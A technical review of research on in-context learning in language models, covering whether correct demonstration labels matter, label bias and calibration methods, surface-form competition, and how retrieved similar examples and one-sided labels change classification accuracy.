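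They tested models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine datasets, with every number of demonstrations from zero to as many as would fit in the prompt. This didn't require a separate run for each number. A model computes a probability for each token given everything before it, so a single pass over 50 demonstrations also yields predictions for the second label after one example, the third after two, and so on. The random labels were drawn from the training data, so each label appeared about as often as it does among the real ones. This avoids most of the problem with label frequencies in the figures of Yoo and colleagues.

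The table shows $\Delta$ for the three LLaMA-2 models at the largest number of demonstrations.

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | Hate Speech 18 | Medical Question Pairs | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

With natural logarithms, a difference of 0.51 means that the right label was typically about 1.7 times as probable with gold labels, and a difference of 0.80 means 2.2 times. Random labels made the 70-billion-parameter model significantly worse on all nine datasets. Smaller models lost little on the paraphrase and entailment tasks, but they often did no better than guessing on those tasks even with gold labels.

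Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw so little effect because they measured no probabilities, stopped at 16 demonstrations in their main experiments and included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. Some of the tasks may also have been too hard for the models. These explanations are plausible, and the first two can be tested directly. On SST-2, for example, accuracy levelled off after a few demonstrations while the log likelihood kept improving.

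A change in confidence shows that the model's predictions depend on the pairing, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned from its examples how to classify the texts. Someone who already understands film reviews would also become less sure what to answer after seeing a list of random verdicts, and a model that locates a familiar task by Bayesian inference should do the same. If the most probable label stays the same, a user who only wants a classification will not notice a difference.

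A second experiment by Kossen and colleagues tests learning more directly. They asked models to identify who had written each message in a private conversation between two of the paper's authors. After they removed items like links and meeting notes, 109 messages remained, 58 from one person and 51 from the other. A typical message was "Would 10.30am on Tuesday work?"

No training text could have taught a model how these two people write to each other, so it had to learn this from the examples. All three LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing, and accuracy improved with more examples and with larger models. Of all the models tested, only the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B failed. A model may have learned in training that people differ in punctuation or politeness, but it needs the pairing to learn which habits belong to which person. This is stronger evidence than the tests with arbitrary labels,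 because the classes in those tests were familiar. But it comes from one small dataset, and differences in topic may have helped as much as differences in style.

### Limits to learning from the pairing

The same study found that in-context learning differs from ordinary training on labelled data. Models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than the usual ones, and their confidence on flipped labels plateaued below the normal level, even in the longest prompts.

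The order of the examples mattered too. Kossen and colleagues built some prompts with a run of normal labels followed by an equally long run of flipped ones, others with the flipped run first, and others in which normal and flipped labels alternated. All three kinds of prompt contained the same amount of evidence for each rule, so a learner that gave every example equal weight would make the same predictions after each. The models' predictions instead favoured whichever rule had appeared most recently.

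These limits count against describing a prompt as a small training set, but they don't show that models ignore the pairing of texts and labels. If models ignored it, we wouldn't expect their predictions to favor the more recent rule.

### Label choice and learning from more examples

If examples both specify a task and teach it, the two effects might be separate. Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025), in *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, tested this by changing the label words while keeping every text in its correct class. They write the prediction as a product:

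$$p(\tau(y) \mid x, D_\tau) \propto q(\tau(y) \mid x, D_\tau)\; p(\tau(y) \mid x).$$

Here $\tau(y)$ is the word that stands for class $y$, and $D_\tau$ is the set of demonstrations with those words as labels. The first factor is the contribution of learning, which under the hypothesis stays roughly the same whatever the words are. The second factor is what the model would predict without demonstrations, and it depends on the words.

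To get label sets that ranged from useless to natural, the researchers started from random words and replaced them one at a time, keeping the changes that made the correct classes more probable on a small set of labelled sentences. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the search for labels for three emotion classes produced "biomedical", "malware" and "cloudy" with 10 sentences, "panic", "rage" and "Cheers" with 40, and "fear", "angry" and "happy" with 70.

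They then tested Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters on up to 40 demonstrations. With three classes and no demonstrations, accuracy ranged from 33 per cent (chance) to 87 per cent, depending on the labels. Accuracy generally rose with more demonstrations for both good and bad labels, and the label sets that had higher accuracy at the start mostly kept their lead. This contradicts the idea that small models cannot learn from demonstrations with unhelpful labels. But accuracy barely improved for some of the worst label sets, especially with five classes, and the rate of improvement depended on both the labels and the size of the model.

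Marinescu and colleagues at first called the two effects "largely independent". In the abstract of the version for the 2026 ICML conference, they write only that the effects influence performance "in distinct ways". The more cautious wording fits the results better, although accuracy can't really settle the matter. For two labels $a$ and $b$, the product implies

$$\ln\frac{p(a \mid x, D)}{p(b \mid x, D)} = \ln\frac{q(a \mid x, D)}{q(b \mid x, D)} + \ln\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)}.$$

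Suppose the examples triple the odds of the right label. If those odds were 1 to 2, they become 3 to 2 and the answer changes from wrong to right. If they were 1 to 10, they become 3 to 10 and the answer stays wrong. The learning is identical in both cases, but accuracy improves only in the first. Flat accuracy curves for bad labels are therefore compatible with full independence, and a stable ranking doesn't prove it. Comparing the changes in log odds across label sets would be a better test. The results also come from a single collection of 1,000 synthetic sentences about emotions, so they may not carry over to harder tasks.

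### Predicting labels without stating the rule

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four instruction-tuned models 100 or 200 labelled examples of invented rules, which a model cannot simply recall from training. Each rule was defined over seven or eight attributes, each with the value low, medium or high. A rule might require two particular attributes to be high, whatever the values of the others. The researchers checked that the examples were sufficient to identify the correct rule.

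On new cases, the models predicted the label correctly 67 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When asked to state the rule, they recovered it completely at most 6 per cent of the time. They usually listed nearly all the attributes as relevant. Applying the stated rules to the same new cases gave only 50 to 63 per cent accuracy.

Models can evidently use pairings they could not have memorised, but they may do so without working out the underlying rule in a form they can state. They might, for example, compare each new case with similar examples, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Its tables of invented attributes are also very different from film reviews. The experiment does suggest that "learning the task" covers several abilities, and that good predictions alone don't show which of these a model has.

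### Common ground

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Min and colleagues acknowledge that datasets differ and that it is important to find out when models need correct labels. Yoo and colleagues accept that other parts of a demonstration, such as the kind of text it contains, can matter even more than the correct label. Both agree that models acquire a great deal of knowledge in training and that familiar label words help them use it.

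The three studies disagree more about the effect of model size. Pan and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues found that correct pairings matter more as models grow. Yoo and colleagues found that the slope stopped rising at about 6 billion parameters, although they tested this on only six datasets and ran GPT-3 just once. All three studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so the trends may not hold for current models.

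## How much examples add when the prompt already names the labels

If demonstrations only show a model which labels exist and how to write them, a sentence listing the labels should have the same effect. Long and colleagues tested this by adding such a sentence to their very short instructions. For entailment, they instructed the model to assign a label from "entailment" and "non-entailment". The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the original prompt, with the list added, with five examples added, and with both.

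| Model | Neither | Labels named | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 58.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| Mistral | 64.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

For ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 Instruct, listing the labels helped slightly more than giving examples. Adding examples to the list changed accuracy by −0.2 and +0.7 points, respectively. With the list alone, more than 99 per cent of both models' answers were already valid, so there were almost no invalid answers for examples to correct. This is probably the best evidence that examples mainly control how answers are worded. But adding examples to the list still raised accuracy by 3.1 points for Mistral and 11.6 for Llama 2.

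### What the averages hide

ChatGPT's average barely changed because gains on some datasets offset losses on others. When the prompt already listed the labels, adding examples raised its accuracy by 7.7 points on TREC but lowered it by 4.6 on RTE and 3.9 on Hate Speech 18. The gain on TREC must come from choosing the correct label more often, because 96.9 per cent of answers were valid both with and without examples. GPT-3.5 Instruct's small average gain depends on WNLI, which has only 71 texts. Without that dataset, examples lowered its average by 0.6 points.

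Llama 2 often gave answers that were not on the list. When the prompt only named the labels, 86.9 per cent of its answers were valid, compared with 98.3 per cent when the prompt also contained examples. Dividing accuracy by the share of valid answers gives the accuracy among valid answers, which helps to show where Llama 2's gain came from. Each cell in the next table gives the figure with the list alone, then with the list and examples.

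| Dataset | Accuracy | Valid answers | Accuracy among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 58.1 → 76.5 | 89.7 → 98.3 | 64.8 → 77.8 |
| Medical Question Pairs | 60.2 → 72.3 | 92.6 → 98.5 | 65.0 → 73.4 |
| AG News | 62.7 → 73.8 | 80.3 → 99.3 | 78.1 → 74.4 |
| TREC | 51.4 → 74.4 | 65.6 → 99.0 | 78.4 → 75.1 |

On AG News and TREC, the whole gain came from additional valid answers. On the two paraphrase datasets, where a list of labels doesn't specify what counts as equivalent, roughly two-thirds of the gain came from better choices between labels. These shares are approximate because the texts that Llama 2 answered validly only with examples may be harder than the rest. Mistral also improved on the medical questions, from 80.8 to 87.2 per cent, although nearly all its answers were valid both with and without examples.

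The list of labels can change how a model classifies a text. On MRPC, it raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 35.5 to 72.6 per cent, while the share of valid answers rose by only 11.8 points. At least 25 points of the improvement must therefore have come from different choices among valid answers, unless the zero-shot score is wrong, which is possible because the published figures for this dataset are inconsistent.

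Examples can't always replace a list of the labels. Five examples show at most five of the six TREC classes. Llama 2 scored 57.0 per cent on TREC with examples alone and 74.4 per cent with examples and the list, although 94.8 per cent of its answers were valid without the list.

### Tests on newer models

Krishna Kumar named the labels in every prompt, for example by asking the model to classify a review "as POS or NEG". The gain of nearly 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is therefore in addition to any benefit from naming the labels. The gains for the seven other models vary a lot. The table gives average accuracy across the eight datasets, calculated from the published results, without examples and with eight correctly labelled ones.

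| Model | Average | Quora question pairs | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.3 → 66.9 | 24.7 → 65.6 | 63.9 → 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.1 → 71.3 | 42.4 → 69.3 | 67.6 → 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 63.2 → 79.7 | 40.3 → 77.3 | 66.0 → 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 → 79.3 | 40.6 → 78.4 | 69.2 → 64.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.7 → 79.5 | 65.2 → 80.0 | 72.4 → 72.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 → 78.3 | 84.2 → 85.8 | 75.9 → 65.8 |
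| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.5 → 85.4 | 80.7 → 82.5 | 75.2 → 74.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.1 → 84.4 | 85.0 → 81.4 | 83.6 → 78.0 |

Examples helped most where the model did badly without them. The four weakest models gained 10 to 24 points on average, and the four strongest gained 1 to 6. Most of Qwen's gain came from one hate-speech dataset, where its accuracy rose from 41.3 to 78.1 per cent. On MRPC, examples lowered the accuracy of five of the eight models.

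These scores leave out unreadable replies, which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave to 12.9 per cent of the AG News stories and 5.9 per cent of the Quora pairs when it had no examples. Counting every unreadable reply as correct would raise its accuracy without examples to only 79.1 per cent on AG News and 44.1 per cent on the Quora pairs. With eight examples, it scored 85.6 and 78.4 per cent. The paper doesn't report how many replies were unreadable with examples, so those two scores may be slightly too high.

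Dwivedi and Soni also listed the labels in the prompt when they tested models, including larger and commercial ones, on 200 AG News stories. With the best number of examples for each model, macro-F1 rose from 0.89 to 0.92 for Gemini Flash Lite and from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini, but neither gain was statistically significant. Llama 4 Scout did best with no examples, at 0.88, and fell to 0.69 with one.

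The evidence on named labels therefore comes from the 2023 models that Long and colleagues tested and from mostly small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025. It does not cover the strongest current models. The newer tests also didn't let models reason at length before answering, since Krishna Kumar allowed three tokens per reply and Dwivedi and Soni allowed 20.

### A preference for one label

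The Quora and MRPC results suggest that part of the improvement has little to do with learning what a paraphrase is. About 37 per cent of the Quora pairs are duplicates and about 67 per cent of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model would get those scores by always answering "SIMILAR". If it always answered "DIFFERENT", it would score about 63 per cent on Quora and 33 per cent on MRPC.

Without examples, Llama 3.2 3B scored 42.4 and 67.6 per cent, close to the pattern for "SIMILAR". After a single correctly labelled example, it scored 64.6 and 33.6 per cent, almost exactly the pattern for "DIFFERENT". The example raised accuracy on one dataset by 22 points and lowered it on the other by 34, apparently because the model switched from mostly choosing one label to mostly choosing the other. Krishna Kumar doesn't report how often the model chose each label, so this is an inference from the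 scores.

Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also scored close to what it would have scored by always answering "SIMILAR". With eight examples, it scored 78.4 per cent on Quora, well above what any constant answer could achieve, so it was clearly telling the pairs apart. It may have been able to do so from the start, but a strong preference for "SIMILAR" hid this ability. Eight examples with flipped labels still raised its score to 71.6 per cent, which fits that explanation better than the idea that it learned the distinction from correct labels.

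Researchers call this kind of preference *label bias*, a tendency to favour one label regardless of the text. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words that were common in the training data. After three positive film reviews followed by one negative, the 2.7-billion-parameter version classified nearly 90 per cent of new reviews as negative. In another case, swapping the order of two examples lowered its accuracy from 88.5 to 51.3 per cent.

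Examples can introduce label bias as well as remove it. This may explain part of the harm that examples did in the AG News tests of Dwivedi and Soni, who arranged them by class. One or two examples can't show all four labels, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst with two.

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured label bias directly on 279 tasks, using prompts with instructions and scoring only the permitted labels. Their first measure is the spread of accuracy across the classes, divided by overall accuracy:

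$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{\text{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|}(\text{acc}_i - \text{acc})^2}.$$

Here $\text{acc}_i$ is the accuracy on class $i$ and $|Y|$ is the number of classes. If a model gets 95 per cent of one class right and 25 per cent of another equally common class, the RSD is 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58. The Llama 2 models had an average RSD of 0.6 or more with zero or two examples, and about 0.4 with eight. Using 16 examples brought little or no further improvement.

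RSD can fall when examples remove bias, but it also falls when a model gets better at telling the classes apart, because the accuracies all move towards 100 per cent. The second measure averages the probability of each label, giving every class equal weight, and computes how far the averages are from an even split. This distance was as high as 0.25 without examples and about 0.05 in the best case with them. For two labels, 0.25 means average probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent, and 0.05 means 55 and 45. Instruction-tuned models often scored worse than base models on this measure, even though their accuracy was higher and more even across the classes.

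### How calibration works

*Calibration* tries to remove label bias without adding any examples. Zhao and colleagues estimate the bias by giving the model an input with no content:

1. They keep the prompt as it is but put "N/A" where the text should be. In one prompt with two film comments as examples, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618 and "Negative" 0.382.
2. They compute the probabilities for the real text. Suppose these are 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative", so the uncalibrated answer is "Positive".
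3. They divide each probability by the one for "N/A". This gives 0.58/0.618 ≈ 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 ≈ 1.10 for "Negative".
4. They choose the label with the larger result, which is now "Negative".

The model gave "Positive" a probability above 0.5 for the text, but a lower probability than it gave "Positive" for the input "N/A". With two labels, calibration is equivalent to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618.

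If examples helped only by removing label bias, they should add nothing after calibration. The next table compares the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with no examples and with eight, before and after calibration. CB is a three-class entailment dataset, and DBPedia contains descriptions classified into 14 topics.

| Dataset | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43.9 → 79.1 | 73.9 → 84.3 |
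| DBPedia | 22.0 → 82.3 | 59.7 → 86.9 |
| SST-2 | 71.6 → 95.6 | 75.8 → 95.3 |
| CB | 30.4 → 59.6 | 48.2 → 65.0 |
| RTE | 57.8 → 66.2 | 57.8 → 65.5 |
| TREC | 47.4 → 45.6 | 57.4 → 66.9 |

Examples added 26 points on average before calibration and 15 after it, so label bias seems to account for about two-fifths of the average gain, and for most of the gain on AG News. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the average gain instead rose from 7 points before calibration to 12 after. Examples apparently improved that model's classification but also introduced a new bias that hid much of the improvement.

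These estimates depend on how neutral "N/A" is. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that an entailment prompt with "N/A" as both premise and hypothesis contains two identical texts, which a model may take as entailment. The calibration would then correct for a bias that the model doesn't have with real texts.

The subject of a dataset can also favour a label. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave GPT-J random English words in a hate-speech task, and it preferred neither label. When they drew the words from the hate-speech dataset itself, GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. They therefore calibrate with random words from the unlabelled texts, averaging over 20 such samples:

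$$\hat{y} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y} \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} P(y \mid r_j, C)},$$

where $C$ is the rest of the prompt and $r_j$ is a string of random words of about the usual length. With this correction, a tweet to which the model gives a 0.90 probability of "hate" counts as neutral, because 0.90/0.95 is less than 0.10/0.05.

Fei and colleagues tested the method on three collections of tweets, labelled for hate, irony and offensive language. After calibration, GPT-3's average macro-F1 was 61.4 without examples and 63.1 with 16, while GPT-J's fell from 65.9 to 62.7. Examples therefore did little to help either model classify these tweets. A task instruction raised GPT-3's calibrated score with eight examples from 61.8 to 68.6, but lowered that of an instruction-tuned successor from 71.9 to 68.1, so instructions don't reliably help.

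A third source of bias is the subject matter of the examples. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, built several sets of news examples with the same labels in the same order. When all the stories related to business, GPT-J gave the business label an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 to 0.28 for the other sets.

In-Context Calibration corrects for this bias by estimating it from the examples themselves. It takes each example in turn, hides its label and asks the model to classify the text using the remaining examples. It then repeats this with the words of the text in random order. The average of these predictions replaces the "N/A" probabilities in the division. Over 27 datasets, this raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.60. With arbitrary labels, where the model must learn the pairing from the examples, the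 score rose from 0.40 to 0.49. Label bias can therefore also make a model look worse at learning from examples than it is.

### Competition between wordings

Candidate scoring can also go wrong when a model divides its probability among several wordings of one answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". Suppose the options are "computer" and "phone", and the model gives 0.20 to "computer", 0.25 to "PC" and 0.30 to "phone". Candidate scoring picks "phone", although the two words for a computer total 0.45.

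Holtzman and colleagues divide each option's probability given the question by its probability in the general context of the task, without the question. If "computer" has a probability of 0.20 with the question and 0.05 without it, and "phone" has 0.30 and 0.12, the results are 4.0 and 2.5, so "computer" is chosen. The arithmetic is the same as in calibration, but the reason for it is different. Here "phone" may have the higher initial probability only because the other answer's probability is split between "computer" and a second word for the same thing.

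Naming the options or giving an example should reduce this competition between wordings by showing which one to use. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, using six models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. They use the fact that other wordings can't change the answer if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the two best options. For example, if those options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left, and adding all of it to the second would not close the gap.

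On MMLU exam questions, listing the options without the question raised their total probability from 0 to 67 per cent on average. Adding the question then raised that total by only about 3 points, but it raised accuracy by 12. Further examples also increased the probability of the listed options while accuracy stayed roughly level, so a prompt can do a lot to fix the wording of an answer without much improving the choice.

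Two base models, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3, were less accurate when the prompt listed the options. The strongest instruction-tuned models needed the list, and dividing by a baseline probability generally made them less accurate. But each of these questions has its own options, so an earlier example can't show which words the next answer should use. Examples might matter more in ordinary classification, where the set of labels is the same for every text.

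### Separating better choices from less bias

Accuracy can't distinguish a model that has become better at telling two classes apart from one that has only lost its bias. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold would do this. For labels $a$ and $b$, give each text the score

$$s(x) = \ln \frac{P(a \mid x, C)}{P(b \mid x, C)}.$$

The *ROC curve* plots the share of true cases of $a$ that a classifier finds against its share of false alarms, for every possible threshold on this score. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen text from class $a$ scores higher than one from class $b$, with ties counted as half:

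$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_a) > s(x_b)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x_a) = s(x_b)\big).$$

An area of 0.5 means the scores carry no information about the class, and 1 means they separate the classes perfectly. Calibration subtracts the same constant from every score. This can change which texts fall above the threshold but not their order, so the area stays the same.

Suppose a model without examples gives "positive" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.75 to two favourable reviews and 0.66 and 0.55 to two unfavourable ones. It labels all four positive, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. But both favourable reviews score higher than both unfavourable ones, so the area under the ROC curve is already 1. If examples lower the last two probabilities to 0.30 and 0.10, they remove the model's bias towards "positive", which raises accuracy to 100 per cent and leaves the area unchanged.

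Now suppose the original probabilities were 0.90 and 0.60 for the favourable reviews and 0.75 and 0.55 for the unfavourable ones. Only three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the area is 0.75. No single threshold classifies all four reviews correctly. If examples raised the area to 1, they would improve discrimination.

Zhao and colleagues show that the first situation can arise with a real model. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.68, without changing the probabilities, brought accuracy on the validation reviews to 94 per cent.

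The comparison works best if every text gets the same examples. If the examples change from text to text, the bias may change too, which would disturb the order of the scores. With more than two classes, one can compute the area for each pair of classes and take the average. A larger area wouldn't show whether the examples taught the model where the boundary lies or only made clear which task to do.

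Models that reason before answering pose a further difficulty. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) describes such a model as producing a reasoning text $z$ and then a label $y$. The probability of the label is therefore a sum over every possible line of reasoning:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z).$$

A single run gives only one term of this sum. Running the model many times and counting how often it chooses each label would estimate the sum, but would take much more computation than reading off one set of probabilities.

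### Tasks with many classes

Label bias can be severe when there are many classes. The 14 classes of DBPedia are equally common, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.67 between how common a class name is on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it.

On the task with 14 classes, the largest GPT-3 gained most from the first example. Its calibrated accuracy rose from 59.7 per cent without examples to 85.3 per cent with one, and seven more added less than 2 points. One example can show only one class, so it can't have taught the model the other 13. It probably made the task clear, after which descriptive names like "book" and "artist" were enough. The TREC classes have vaguer names, and there calibrated accuracy rose from 57.4 per cent without examples to 75.7 per cent with one, then fell to 66.9 per cent with eight.

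When label names are vague, a prompt can define the classes instead of giving examples of them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave three people and 13 language models revised instructions, with clearer definitions, rules for what to include and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions. For models like these, a few examples may be easier to follow than a detailed definition, though the experiment didn't compare the two.

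Such comparisons are hard to make fairly when there are dozens of classes. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) varies all three in annotation tasks, including Manifesto, a dataset with 49 label names. One of its prompts combines examples with all 49 names, while the prompts with definitions show only 30 entries. A difference in accuracy between these prompts could come from the missing names as easily as from the definitions.

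## How similar examples and one-sided labels change the answer

Most of the experiments described so far drew their examples at random. A random example may have little to do with the text being classified, so these experiments could understate what a model can learn from examples. Someone unsure whether a forum post counts as hate speech would learn more from the label on a very similar post than on an unrelated one.

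### Retrieval by sentence similarity

Retrieval chooses a new set of examples for each text. It relies on an embedding model, which turns a sentence $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$ such that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$s(x, x_i) = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(x_i)}{\lVert e(x) \rVert \, \lVert e(x_i) \rVert}.$$

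The software computes this score for every text in a labelled collection and puts the highest-scoring texts into the prompt with their labels. Long and colleagues retrieved five examples this way for each text to be classified, using the embedding model SimCSE. Their collections ranged from 635 texts for WNLI to 120,000 for AG News. A prompt with five retrieved examples is as short as one with five random examples, but choosing the retrieved examples uses far more labelled data.

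The table compares results with random and retrieved examples, averaged over the datasets. The first column of figures, in percentage points, covers only texts for which the model gave a valid answer both with and without examples.

| Model | Wrong to right minus right to wrong | Newly valid answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.8 → 5.6 | 18.7 → 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 2.4 → 5.2 | 15.4 → 15.6 |
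| Mistral | 0.4 → 4.7 | 13.8 → 15.3 |
| Llama 2 | −0.9 → 0.3 | 20.4 → 20.6 |

Retrieving similar examples barely changed how many answers became valid, but it improved the choice between labels for all four models. This supports Long and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval mainly helps discrimination.

The improvement came mostly from correcting more wrong answers. The share of ChatGPT's answers that went from wrong to right rose from 13.1 to 15.7 per cent, while the share that went from right to wrong fell only from 10.4 to 10.1 per cent. For GPT-3.5 Instruct, the share that went from right to wrong rose slightly. Long and colleagues had suggested that random examples turn right answers wrong because the examples are irrelevant to the text. If that were the main cause, more relevant examples should have prevented many more of these errors.

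Retrieval also helped on some tasks far more than on others. Compared with random examples, it raised accuracy by 11 to 23 points on the question types of TREC, 4 to 9 on AG News and 5 to 7 on Hate Speech 18. On SST-2, RTE and the two paraphrase datasets, it changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 Instruct by −2.3 to 2.1 points. A likely reason is that news stories with similar wording usually belong to the same section, while two sentence pairs about the same subject can easily differ in whether the first sentence implies the second.

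The published discrimination scores leave out much of the gain on TREC. Mistral's accuracy was 20 points higher with retrieved examples than with random ones, but its discrimination term was only 0.4 higher. The rest of the gain came mainly from answers that became valid only when examples were added, which the term does not count. With retrieved examples instead of random ones, the share of these answers that were correct rose from about 75 to 89 per cent for Mistral and from about 61 to 84 per cent for Llama 2. Both kinds of example showed the models how to answer, but the retrieved ones were much better at showing which class was correct.

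### Examples from a single class

Similar texts often have the same label, so a model could benefit from retrieved examples just by repeating the most common label in the prompt. To test this, Long and colleagues used each text's correct label to control which labels appeared in its prompt. All five examples came from the correct class in the *same-class* conditions, and none did in the *other-class* conditions. They ran each condition with random and with retrieved examples. These prompts can't be used in practice, because building them requires knowing the correct label.

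The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, compared with a prompt without examples.

| Examples | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 Instruct | Mistral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any class, random | 19.3 | 14.0 | 8.9 | 17.0 |
| Any class, retrieved | 22.0 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Same class, random | 13.7 | 6.1 | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Same class, retrieved | 17.4 | 10.3 | 19.4 | 27.2 |
| Other classes, random | −8.4 | 10.8 | −7.1 | −9.2 |
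| Other classes, retrieved | −17.5 | 4.5 | −12.5 | −15.3 |

A model that always copied a label from the prompt would score 100 per cent in the same-class conditions and 0 in the other-class ones. With retrieved examples, the four models scored 69 to 84 per cent when the examples were same-class and 37 to 63 per cent when they were other-class. The models evidently copied labels some of the time, and more often when the examples resembled the text.

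AG News gives the clearest evidence that similarity matters. In both other-class conditions, the examples came from the three wrong classes and the share of valid answers was nearly the same, but accuracy was 19 to 35 points lower with similar examples than with random ones. Llama 2 scored 64 per cent with random examples and 29 per cent with similar ones. Some of these errors may have been reasonable. If the five stories most like a report on Google's share offering are all labelled "business", a careful reader might also choose "business" for the report, even though its label in the dataset is science and technology.

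The two-class datasets are harder to interpret. When ChatGPT classified tweets after five random examples from the wrong class, its share of valid answers fell from 89 to about 25 per cent. Its valid answers became slightly more accurate, so it lost accuracy mainly because it gave fewer usable answers, and copying the label in the examples contributed little. Perhaps it avoided that label because it did not fit and, without having seen the other one, made up its own wording, but the published figures do not show what it wrote.

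GPT-3.5 Instruct sometimes did the opposite of copying. On the news sentences of MRPC, it gained 25.5 points from random examples that all had the wrong label and only 3.4 from examples that all had the right one. On the tweets, it gained 20.3 points with the wrong label and lost 4.0 with the right one. Long and colleagues' claim that other-class examples greatly reduce performance holds for the other three models but not for this one. It is unclear why this model did better after seeing only the wrong label.

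The same-class conditions also show that some variety in the labels helps. With random examples from the correct class, the share of newly valid answers was 2 to 6 points lower than with random examples from any class. Five examples with the same label give a model less information about which other labels exist. ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 Instruct also had lower accuracy with same-class examples than with mixed ones, although every label in the prompt was the right answer.

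### When models copy a label

Long and colleagues connect their results to a model's tendency to repeat the label of an example that resembles the text. Lyu, Min and colleagues had observed this tendency with incorrect labels and called it the "copy effect" in *Z-ICL* (2023). In *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024), Zhao, Ye and colleagues tried to predict when copying happens. They classified prompts by whether the model recognises the task and whether the prompt contains a similar example.

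To measure recognition, they chose a word that describes the task and checked how highly the model's internal layers ranked it at the label in an example. The score is

$$\text{PIR} = \max_{\ell} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_{\ell}(w)},$$

where $\text{rank}_{\ell}(w)$ is the position of the word $w$ among all the words that layer $\ell$ could predict. When the examples paired France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, the word "capital" reached first place in one layer of Llama 2 7B, for a score of 1. When the labels were "bar" and "foo", the score fell to about 0.

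By this measure, the models recognised the task on SST-2 and on two small collections about capital cities and the colours of objects, but not on TREC or on a dataset of emotions in conversations. The prompts normally contained no task description. The table summarises what eight models with up to 40 billion parameters did in each situation.

| | Similar example in the prompt | No similar example |
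|---|---|---|
| **Task recognised** | The model uses its existing knowledge and the similar example's label | The model uses its existing knowledge, and one example helps nearly as much as many |
| **Task not recognised** | The model copies the similar example's label | The model often gives the label of the first example |

If the similar example had a wrong label, larger models were less likely than smaller ones to copy that label when they recognised the task, but more likely to copy it when they did not. Zhao and colleagues think this is because larger models are better both at keeping to a task they recognise and at identifying which example resembles the text.

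This scheme fits the retrieval results fairly well. Retrieval helped most on TREC and hardly at all on SST-2 for three of the four models, as expected if similar examples matter most when a model doesn't recognise the task. The scheme also helps reconcile the claims that labels hardly matter and that they matter a lot, since random labels on unrelated film reviews should do little harm, while a wrong label on a similar TREC question should do a great deal.

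The main weakness of the experiment is that the "similar example" was the test text itself. Copying the answer to an identical question is sensible even for a model that could work it out, so the results may overstate how much models copy from examples that are only similar. In a separate test, the researchers used sentences similar in meaning to the test text and sentences with similar words but the opposite meaning. The models followed the labels of both kinds much more than those of random sentences, and slightly more when the meaning was similar, so a model can copy the label of an example that means the opposite of the test text.

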